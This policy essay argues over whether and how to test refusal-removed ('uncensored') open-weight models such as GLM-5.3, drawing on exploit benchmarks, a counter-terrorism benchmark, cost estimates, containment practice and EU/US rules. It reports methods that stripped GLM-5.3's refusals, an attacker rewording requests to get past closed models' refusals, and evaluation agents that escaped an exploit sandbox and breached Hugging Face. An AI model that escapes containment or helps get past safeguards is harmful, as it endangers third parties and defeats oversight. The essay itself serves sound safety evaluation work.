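*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). The standard error of this 1.5-point difference would be about 2.3 points even if every attempt were independent, so the result doesn't show that either model is better. On a second test, which required models to take control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded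 on none.

A success rate per attempt may not show how many different flaws a model can exploit. The 410 attempts would allow ten for each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. A model could reach 50 successes by exploiting five flaws on all ten attempts, or all 41 about once each. The second model would be more useful to an attacker who could keep trying. In earlier tests described in Anthropic's *exploit evals*, Mythos Preview ran its own code through 21 of the 41 flaws when results from two versions of the test were combined.

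An exploit's reliability matters too, since an attacker may get only one chance against a real target. For one flaw, known public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Neither a multiple-choice score nor a count of successful exploits would show that difference.

Anthropic's researchers also used the GLM models in less structured sessions. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This test comes closer to measuring practical help than any benchmark score does, but it was a single session with an expert, so it can't show what a beginner would achieve.

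In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals, with 50 simulated runs for each. The model complied in 64 per cent of runs with one method, 92 per cent with another and 100 per cent with the third, which used a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to remove the refusals. With only 50 runs, the altered copy's true refusal rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. On other sets of clearly harmful requests, it still refused 2 to 12 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent before the change.

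The study doesn't establish that the same GLM-5.3 weights produced both the full compliance and the hacking results close to Mythos Preview's. Vonk attributes the 50 exploits simply to GLM-5.3 and the full compliance to the uncensored copy, and he reports no exploit score for that copy. Its scores on science questions did not fall, which makes a large loss of hacking skill less likely, but a science test could miss damage that appears only over hundreds of steps.

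Nor does the study measure the modified versions of GLM-5.3 that other people put online within days of its release.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not release the weights of its own models. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival and that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test that model's successors. He thinks Anthropic's concern may be both sincere and commercially convenient.

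Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but this comparison favours Anthropic more than it first appears to. According to Vonk, only one of the three attacks could be tried on Claude, which refused. The other two require more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. Limiting that control is an advantage of keeping a model closed, but the failed attacks don't show that Claude's trained refusals would survive if someone obtained the weights.

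The near tie with Mythos Preview also depends on how Anthropic counted. On ExploitBench, with partial credit included, CAISI's best-of-three score for GLM-5.3 was 61.1 per cent of the maximum, while the best American result was 100 per cent. CAISI judged the model to be about four months behind the American leaders in cyber skills. Z.ai also reported a clear deficit, though it had every reason to present its model well. Baptista and Chen give its ExploitBench figures as 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. In a timed test of exploit-writing, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

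Some of the disagreement may come from comparing GLM-5.3 with different American models. CAISI, which has no product to sell, agrees with Anthropic that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model. Only Anthropic's tests support the finding that the altered copy kept its general skill, so an independent tester would need to repeat them and also give that copy the exploit tasks.

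## Would systematic testing tell decision-makers anything they do not already know?

Testing an uncensored release would tell decision-makers most about the tasks the original model refuses, because nobody knows how well the model would do them. It would tell them little new about tasks the original already attempts, which include most of the hacking tests that governments run today. The value of a test also depends on whether its result could change anyone's decision.

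### How refusals blur a score

Suppose an original release solves 80 of 200 test tasks, fails 90 and refuses 30. Its capability is 40 per cent if it couldn't have solved any of the refused tasks, and 55 per cent (110 out of 200) if it could have solved all of them.

Suppose the developer has promised not to publish the weights of any model that can solve at least half the tasks. The original model reaches that limit only if it could solve at least 20 of the 30 tasks it refused, and only a test without refusals can show whether it could. If the limit were 35 or 60 per cent, the original's result would already settle the question.

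The model solved 47 per cent of the 170 tasks it attempted, but that rate may not hold for the tasks it refused. Those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, because models often refuse a request because of its wording or stated purpose rather than its difficulty. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build exploits when the request had no malicious framing.

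So the tester removes the model's refusals and runs all 200 tasks again:

| Tasks | Original solves | Uncensored copy solves |
|---|---|---|
| 170 that the original attempts | 80 | 75 |
| 30 that the original refuses | unknown | 22 |
| All 200 | 80 to 110 | 97 |

The copy solves 48.5 per cent, which is under the limit. But it lost some skill when the tester altered it, and a person who has both versions can avoid most of that loss by trying the original first and using the copy only when the original refuses. That person solves 80 + 22 = 102 tasks, or 51 per cent, which is over the limit. A developer who looked only at the copy's total would have published the weights. (With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a real decision this close to the limit would call for more tasks.)

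How much refusals obscure a model's capability varies greatly between subjects. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's 13 simulated cyberattacks, so refusals hid none of its skill there. When a model refuses most requests on a subject, the share it could complete if it didn't refuse could be almost anywhere between zero and 100 per cent.

### Decisions that depend on the hidden skill

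A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do without refusals, since anyone will be able to remove them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. A temporary restriction gives the developer time, but it ends when the weights are released. Tests of the uncensored copies people then make come too late to inform that release, though they can inform the next one.

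Defenders need to know how soon attackers will have a given skill. AISI puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber skills, and Barry puts GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months. Both figures describe models as originally released, so they apply directly to hacking tasks that those versions don't refuse. For tasks they do refuse, the delay could be longer. If removing refusals set a model back to the level of one released two months earlier, a gap of 4 to 7 months would become 6 to 9.

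Instead of testing, defenders could assume that uncensored copies keep all of the original model's capability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5.0 on a desktop computer. Assuming full capability is sensible for organisations deciding whether to patch their software, which they should do anyway. It is less helpful to an analyst who has thousands of uncensored releases to watch and no way of telling which ones matter.

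Some of those releases may hardly work. Young's badly damaged control copy of Gemma-4-31B lost 53 points on one programming test, and a copy in that state would be a poor tool for writing malware even if it never refused a request. A public warning based on its compliance rate would waste defenders' attention and might advertise the copy.

Researchers working on safeguards that resist tampering also need to know how much skill a model loses when someone removes its refusals. Adam Hadley, founder of the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to build refusal into a model so deeply that removing it would destroy the skills that made the model worth taking. To judge whether a developer has managed this, a tester has to compare the protected model's loss with that of similar unprotected models. Suppose the protected model loses 12 points. The protection accounts for about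 2 of those points if the unprotected models lose 10, but about 11 if they lose only 1.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which measures whether models agree to help terrorists and how much their answers would help. The team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were third-party uncensored releases, which the team compared with their standard counterparts.

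The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism that Tech Against Terrorism had listed. Each prompt had three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The models got one attempt at each prompt, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks, so the team treats its figures as lower bounds.

To measure uplift, the team had software run the web searches a competent person might run, then graded how much each model's answer added to the search results. By this standard, almost a third of the answers gave meaningful uplift. Unlike in the biology trials, nobody tried to use the answers.

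Models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security (how plotters avoid detection) and about planning or running operations with AI agents. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

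Most of this evidence concerns models with their safeguards in place. If each model answered about the same number of prompts, the two uncensored releases produced only 7 per cent of the answers. Even if all of those answers gave uplift, roughly a quarter of the other models' answers must have done so too. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so the open-weight models did not all do worse than the closed ones.

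The two uncensored releases complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. With compliance this high, the main thing left to measure is how much capability they kept.

A larger round of tests followed in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five of the models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

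That rule can fail a model that almost always refuses. If 100 of the requests concerned mass-casualty subjects and a model had a 1 per cent chance of answering each, it would have a 63 per cent chance of answering at least one. It would then fail, as would a model that answered all of them. The rule makes sense for a safety standard, since one answer could be enough to do harm, but the failure rate is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are.

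The scores of individual models are more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 after its refusals were removed, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. (The Turkish agency applies the three-in-five figure to models with their safeguards removed, whereas CBS applies it to all the models tested.) The fall shows that the altered model answered requests it had previously refused, but a model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and its answers may be of little use to a terrorist.

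Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to agree on safety benchmarks within months. Specialists in each kind of harm would build and publish the tests. They would score a model's willingness to help separately from the uplift it provides, because a model that agrees to help but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that reliably refuses. The organisation also wants developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before an open release and publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, Tech Against Terrorism suggests a controlled release or none.

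OpenAI published such a test for gpt-oss in August 2025, but Tech Against Terrorism later said it knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had done so. The proposal is therefore more practical than Tech Against Terrorism implied.

### Could testers use the original instead?

If removing refusals barely reduces a model's skill, testers could test the original model on tasks it doesn't refuse and assume that an uncensored copy would do about as well. In most published comparisons, the altered model scored within a few percentage points of the original, so the estimate would usually be close. Testers also wouldn't have to choose among thousands of copies.

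For hacking this is a strong argument, because refusals are a weak barrier even in closed models. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies after telling the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that a model can't tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. Such an attacker would gain little from an uncensored release, except that no company could monitor him or close his account.

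Closed models' safeguards against helping to plan violence can also fail. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to plan attacks they considered "viable", according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

The shortcut works less well on subjects where models refuse more reliably. Testers can get round some refusals by rewording a task, but the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark suggests that many would remain. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, leaving more than half of the requests unanswered. Any estimate of the model's skill would still lack those answers.

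The assumption that little skill is lost also needs checking. The evidence for it comes mainly from small and mid-sized models on short tasks, and a few altered copies lost far more than the average. Testers could compare the original with an altered copy for each major new model. If the two did equally well on hard, long tasks that both attempted, the original's score would be a reasonable guide to the skill of other altered copies, and testers wouldn't need to test every copy uploaded.

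Testing public copies can also underestimate the capability available to a skilled attacker, who might build a better version, as OpenAI's specialists tried to do in the company's worst-case study. If an institute tests three public copies and the best retains 90 per cent of the original model's score, it has shown that people can get at least that much.

A high score is firmer evidence than a low one. If a public copy can already do something dangerous, better copies don't change that conclusion, whereas low scores across all the public copies may be out of date within a week if somebody uploads a good one. An institute that wants to reassure people would need to try to make a strong uncensored version itself, and should date its findings.

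### Has the predicted harm arrived?

In September 2026 Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 gave attackers access to much more hacking capability, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied in October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought even an open release of Claude Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a disaster. He said those who warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

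A wave of critical security flaws then became public, and some people began calling the month "Black October". The most serious flaw was in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and could let an attacker take over a computer hosting a site. But according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researchers who found it were using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. They planned to distribute a fix before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early.

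Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that by 29 October, well-meaning hackers and professional testers had carried out most of the important hacks, so there had been no major damage. He expected that to change eventually.

The next day, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" after an open release of Mythos, but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He thought the word still suited readers who already expected a difficult period. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but gave it little weight because criminals have been robbing such companies for years.

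Lambert's best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw and users updated.

Harm from AI outside hacking is easier to document, but a prominent case involves a closed model. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that Tech Against Terrorism found a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The organisation's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. At least 11 AI tools were involved, so the total can't be attributed to uncensored releases.

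Criminals could be using uncensored releases for serious harm without anyone identifying the model. A closed model's developer can check its records when the police ask, but no developer has a record of how someone uses a model on a private computer. If criminals had used an uncensored release in ten attacks, and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of identifying the model each time, there would be a 35 per cent chance that they missed it in all ten. Prosecutions also come months or years after the event.

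Capability tests would make the lack of visible harm easier to interpret. If the copies in circulation have kept nearly all of GLM-5.3's skill and still cause little harm, something other than the models' skill is limiting attackers, such as good defences or the work of finding victims. That would support Lambert. If the copies have lost much of that skill, the lack of harm so far is weak evidence about what will happen when somebody publishes a better one.

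### Openness, legitimacy and money

People mostly defend open models for reasons that have little to do with refusals. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, as reported in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Hugging Face argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open models give defenders the same class of capability that attackers can reach. The company hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound. Hadley also supports open models, for reasons that include cost, privacy and national independence, but still wants developers to test whether their safeguards can be removed.

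The case for uncensored releases in particular is narrower because it rests on people whose legitimate work the original models refuse to help with, such as security testers and some novelists. These users have their own reason to want capability tests. A security tester who unknowingly uses a damaged copy may miss a flaw that the original would have found, and then tell a client that its network is safe.

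When Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the case of an open model at that level was "more nuanced" to him than earlier scares, because the weakness of computer systems was already visible rather than hypothetical. He attributed much of his uncertainty to not knowing what the model could do. In October, he and his co-host Florian Brand discussed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) whether they had been wrong about the risks and what would change their minds. Capability tests could resolve some of this uncertainty, though they couldn't show how well the world's software will withstand attacks.

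Official testing might also make uncensored releases look respectable. If a government institute reported that a copy had kept 98 per cent of the original model's capability, the publisher would probably put the figure at the top of the download page. But publishers already advertise their copies, and a volunteer leaderboard already ranks them, so refusing to test would not keep them obscure. An institute can reduce this risk by treating the test as a study of the original release and its safeguards, and not endorsing or ranking copies.

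The argument that the money might do more good elsewhere counts for little against a modest testing programme. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands "an unwinnable battle" and would have governments concentrate on security. But the Japanese institute ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench for less than $700 in fees, which is too little to secure many networks.

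Testing before release is a better use of the same money, because the developer can still keep the weights private. If an institute can afford only one test, it should test a version without refusals before the developer publishes. But developers do not always let outsiders test before release, and someone has to check afterwards whether the early test predicted what people went on to build. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should gather more evidence before they intervene, including evidence on the state of vulnerability discovery with open-weight models.

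### When testing is worth doing

Testing is worthwhile when the original release refuses enough of the relevant tasks to leave a decision open. In the example with 200 tasks, the limit of 50 per cent fell within the range that the refusals left uncertain. If it had fallen outside that range, the test would have wasted money. Somebody must also be able to act on the result, whether a developer considering its next release, a defender choosing which threats to prepare for or a researcher comparing safeguards.

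Testing a model is worthwhile only if nobody already has a good estimate of how much capability it loses when its refusals are removed. This condition is currently easy to meet for the largest models and for long tasks. The tester must also either try to make a strong uncensored version or report the result as the least that an attacker could achieve. Finally, the tester must be able to publish the result without guiding people to the most dangerous copy.

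These conditions favour testing for help with biological and chemical weapons and with terrorist attacks. The better original releases refuse many of these requests, so their scores can greatly understate their skill. The conditions are much harder to meet for exploit-writing. GLM-5.3 already attempts that work when asked, so the main reason to test an altered copy is to check once that it does about as well as the original.

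## Who should run the tests, and on which models?

A government institute working with an independent evaluator could test a dozen uncensored copies of each of three original releases for about $75,000 in computing per round. The copies are public, so the testers would rarely need permission. They would have to choose copies by more than popularity alone and run them on machines that keep the models and their answers contained.

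### Choosing the original releases

Three original models would cover most of what decision-makers need: the most capable open-weight model overall, the one best at the dangerous subject under study, and the most capable one that runs on a good home computer. Far more people can use the home-computer model, because few individuals own a machine that could hold the largest ones. If one model qualifies in two categories, the testers can add the runner-up from another developer, whose safety training may respond differently to alteration.

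The choice of models would need frequent revision. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 between those dates. An annual test held in June would have missed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Tying new rounds of tests to gains in capability would work better than scheduling them by date. The testers could start a round whenever an open-weight model scores 100 points higher on CAISI's capability scale than the best one they have tested. A 400-point gain on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 100-point gain multiplies them by about 1.8. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days, but early versions may be crude, so each new model needs one test about two weeks after its weights come out and another about three months later.

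### Choosing the copies

For each original, the testers would first list every uncensored release they can find and group them by family. 10a Labs counted more than two compressed copies for every original uncensored model, so a tester who treated each file as a separate model would measure the same alteration repeatedly. Downloads of a compressed copy should count towards the model it came from.

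The testers could then take the four copies with the most downloads in the past month, the four newest of the others, and four at random from the rest. Ranking by total downloads would favour old copies. A copy with 60,000 downloads over a year averages 5,000 a month, so a new copy with 12,000 in its first month probably has more current users.

Testing only popular copies would probably understate the loss of skill, because users tend to abandon broken copies and recommend good ones. Suppose an original model has 300 uncensored copies. The ten most popular lose 1 percentage point on average, and the other 290 lose 6. A tester who tried only those ten would report a loss of 1 point, but the average loss over all 300 is 5.8 points.

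If the ten popular copies also account for 80 per cent of downloads, the average loss per download is 2 points. A defender who wants to know what most people are running needs that figure, while a researcher studying how alteration affects models needs the average per copy, 5.8 points. The testers can estimate both if they record how they chose each copy. If they test the ten popular copies and ten drawn at random from the other 290, each random copy counts as 29 in the average over all copies.

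Popularity can also mislead about which copies work best. A copy may have many downloads because its publisher is well known or advertises a very low refusal rate, while a skilled attacker may prefer an obscure copy that works better. Some popularity is fraudulent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in May 2026 a malicious upload reached Hugging Face's trending list by impersonating an OpenAI model and copying its description word for word.

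A small random group is better for correcting the estimated average than for finding rare cases. If 5 per cent of the obscure copies are badly damaged, a random group of four has a 19 per cent chance of including one, and a group of 20 has a 64 per cent chance. Even if all 20 were sound, the share of damaged copies could still be as high as 14 per cent. Pooling the random groups from several rounds would narrow that range.

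The testers should write down the sampling rule and save the dated list before they see any scores. Otherwise they could quietly drop a copy whose scores are inconvenient, or lose track of one that a platform removes during the study.

### What a round would cost

One volunteer comparison of 13 copies of a small model took 44 GPU-hours, or about 3.4 per copy. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The computation needed for each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses, so the table scales up the volunteer's total for larger models. It assumes that the small model had 8 billion parameters, the largest of the three originals has 700 billion, the tests stay the same length, and a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent. In the table, the 13 versions are the original release and its 12 copies.

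| Parameters | GPU-hours per version | GPU-hours for 13 versions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.4 | 44 | $132 |
| 32 billion | 14 | 176 | $528 |
| 700 billion | 296 | 3,850 | $11,550 |

The figure in the bottom row may be too high, because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each word. But all the parameters still have to fit in memory, so a volunteer with one graphics card can't make up for the shortage by waiting longer. At 16 bits per parameter, 700 billion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than 17 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each can hold.

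All three rows together come to about $12,000. Running every task four times to reduce noise would raise that to about $49,000.

Agent tasks cost much more per result. The Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench took about 74 hours. At the same speed, a run on a rented eight-GPU server would cost about $1,800, or about $5,300 per version of the model with three attempts per flaw. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", UK AISI / CAISI allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens for one model on one task. A thousand questions with thousand-token answers use a million. If a million tokens cost $1, the network test would add as much as $1,000 per version.

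Running both agent tests on all 13 versions of the largest model would cost about $82,000. Testing only the original and three copies, one from each sampling group, would cost about $25,000 and bring the total for the round to roughly $74,000.

Four such rounds a year would cost about $300,000. A team of five, at $200,000 each including overheads, would cost $1 million. These prices are assumptions, but staff would remain the main expense even if computing cost twice as much. Cutting the number of copies tested would therefore save little, and a government institute that already employs the staff could start cheaply.

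### Handling the copies safely

An uncensored model uploaded by a stranger may contain malware. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), Faisal describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found only five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. At least two were labelled "uncensored" and had a Windows program hidden in the model file. The overall rate is tiny, but a testing programme that deliberately samples obscure uncensored copies would run a higher risk than an ordinary user.

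Testers should therefore open each copy on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or other work. The campaign also used poisoned chat templates, which format each prompt. Replacing each copy's template with the original release's would remove that danger and the kind of formatting fault that spoiled one of Fafuła's runs.

Agent tests need stronger containment than tests that only collect answers, because an agent that can run commands may attack a computer outside the test before anyone notices. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped from ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test, and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An original release might decline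 to attack a real company's computers if it came across them, but testers can't count on an uncensored copy to do the same.

The test machines should have no route to the internet and no credentials that work anywhere else. The targets should be simulated, and somebody on duty should be able to cut the power. Human security testers should try to break out of the set-up before any model runs there. Rented servers may not allow such strict separation, so an institute without its own hardware would pay more than the estimate above. NIST has published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during model evaluation, which a new team could use as a starting point.

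The testers should never pass on altered weights, even to other researchers. Another laboratory that wants to repeat the work can ask for the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the exact file without containing any of it. The testers should also use existing altered versions, since every new one could leak. If a study of skilled attackers needs a new version, a developer or a government laboratory could make one, keep it on the isolated machines and delete it afterwards.

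Harmful answers need tighter control than scores. Testers can encrypt the answers, limit access to the few people who grade them, and set a date for deleting them. Some material should never enter the tests, such as sexual images of children, which even researchers cannot legally possess in many countries. Anyone who reads answers about weapons should pass a background check and work with a second person present. Colleagues who see only scores on mathematics or programming don't need the same vetting, and requiring it would exclude many good statisticians.

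### What the EU and US rules require

In practice, neither the EU's AI Act nor the US testing framework requires the publisher of an uncensored model to have it tested. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that puts the model on the market. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

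If a modifier cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than either limit. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 23,000 hours to reach the lower limit, which would cost roughly $70,000. Reaching the higher limit would take a hundred times as long and cost about $7 million. Young made 42 altered copies for one study, and volunteers have published thousands.

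The publisher of an uncensored release will therefore almost never become a provider under the compute test. This is odd, because removing a capable model's refusals may raise its risk more than a great deal of extra training would. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, since the compute figure is only indicative and the guidelines don't bind the courts. A publisher who did count as a provider would have to document the modification, and would have further duties if the model posed systemic risk.

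The developer of the original model remains responsible for its own release. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, even if they publish the weights. Testing a version without refusals would be a sensible way to meet that duty. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. These rules should pose little risk to a laboratory that alters a model only for research and never releases the copy.

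President Trump ordered the voluntary American framework on 2 June 2026, and a White House official said in August that the government had finished it on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework invites companies to let the government test the hacking skills of the most advanced American models before release. This leaves out most uncensored copies, because several leading open-weight models are Chinese and volunteers publish uncensored copies after the developer's release. An American developer could still submit a version without refusals for testing before publishing the model's weights.

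The June order also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). American officials could therefore learn how much skill uncensored copies keep without the public hearing about it.

### Comparing the possible operators

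No candidate is free of conflicts, and each has something the others lack:

| Operator | Independence | Expertise | Legal authority | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Free of developers, but subject to political orders | Strong in hacking tests, with access to secret knowledge | Varies by country; mostly voluntary agreements in the US | Promoting national industry |
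| Independent evaluator | Depends on who pays | Strong in its speciality | None | Developers may be clients |
| Academics | High | Strong in methods, often short of secure facilities | None | Striking results are easier to publish |
| Developer | Low | Best knowledge of its own model | Can withhold its own weights | Sells the model or a rival to it |
| Hosting platform | Low | Knows downloads and can trace model families | Can remove copies under its own terms | Depends on people uploading models |

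Legal authority matters less for testing uncensored open-weight models than for testing closed ones. A tester needs a company's cooperation to examine a closed model with its safeguards off, but anyone can download an uncensored release. Some publishers make users accept conditions first. Authority matters more before a release, when only the developer has the weights, and after it, when somebody has to act on a bad result.

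Government institutes are the best candidates for the dangerous tests because they have the staff, the security and no product to sell, but they are vulnerable to political control. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Later that month Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible.

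If there was a pause, it was short or partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month and its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. All three are Chinese open-weight models, and NIST lists no assessment of an American model since June. The order could have exempted reports on foreign rivals, or CAISI could have been continuing its earlier practice, since it had published reports on DeepSeek's models before the order.

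CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties include unclassified tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks and assessments of foreign systems, which would cover uncensored copies of Chinese models. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also tasks it with opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Readers in Beijing or Brussels might reasonably doubt a finding from CAISSI alone that Chinese models become unusually dangerous once altered.

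Joint testing would reduce that doubt. CAISI and the British institute have already tested one model together, and both belong to a ten-member network that includes government bodies from Japan, the EU and elsewhere. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes some practices the network has agreed on for automated tests. Common settings would help a great deal, because ExploitBench scores for the same weights have differed widely between testers.

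NIST is developing an evaluation service and guidance that the programme could also use. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, says the service will grade models on data available nowhere else, which would make it hard for a publisher to train a copy on the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Researchers can use the comment period to ask for the guidance to cover altered open-weight models.

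Independent evaluators and academics are well suited to run the ordinary skill tests, which involve no dangerous answers. Young's comparisons show that one researcher can do useful work on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Testing the largest models requires a funder, which shouldn't be a company that sells a competing model. An evaluator that also works for developers should say so and let another group check a sample of its results.

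Developers are well placed to test their own models before release, but not to judge a competitor's model, which Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. An industry body would have a similar problem. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that under a White House plan made with six leading AI developers, the Director of National Intelligence may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Companies that keep their best models closed might dominate such a body, and they would gain commercially from a finding that open release is dangerous.

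Hugging Face has the best records for drawing a sample, but its handling of uncensored models is hard to predict. According to the text archived by ConductAtlas, its content policy bans material designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and material that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals can write malware even if its publisher didn't design it to. In October 2026 the company removed one copy marketed for cyberattacks and left similar ones up, including others from the same publisher. It didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The company may have removed that copy because of its marketing, in which case a publisher could keep a model online by rewriting its description.

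The platform also has reasons to want these models available. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July breach, the safety guardrails of leading models blocked its malware analysis, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. That experience is a good argument for defenders having such models, and it gives the company a stake in the outcome.

Nvidia, whose chips run many of the models on Hugging Face, has agreed to buy the platform for about $11.9 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, and names government limits on open-source AI and Chinese models as a risk to the business. A test result that encouraged such limits could cost Hugging Face and Nvidia money.

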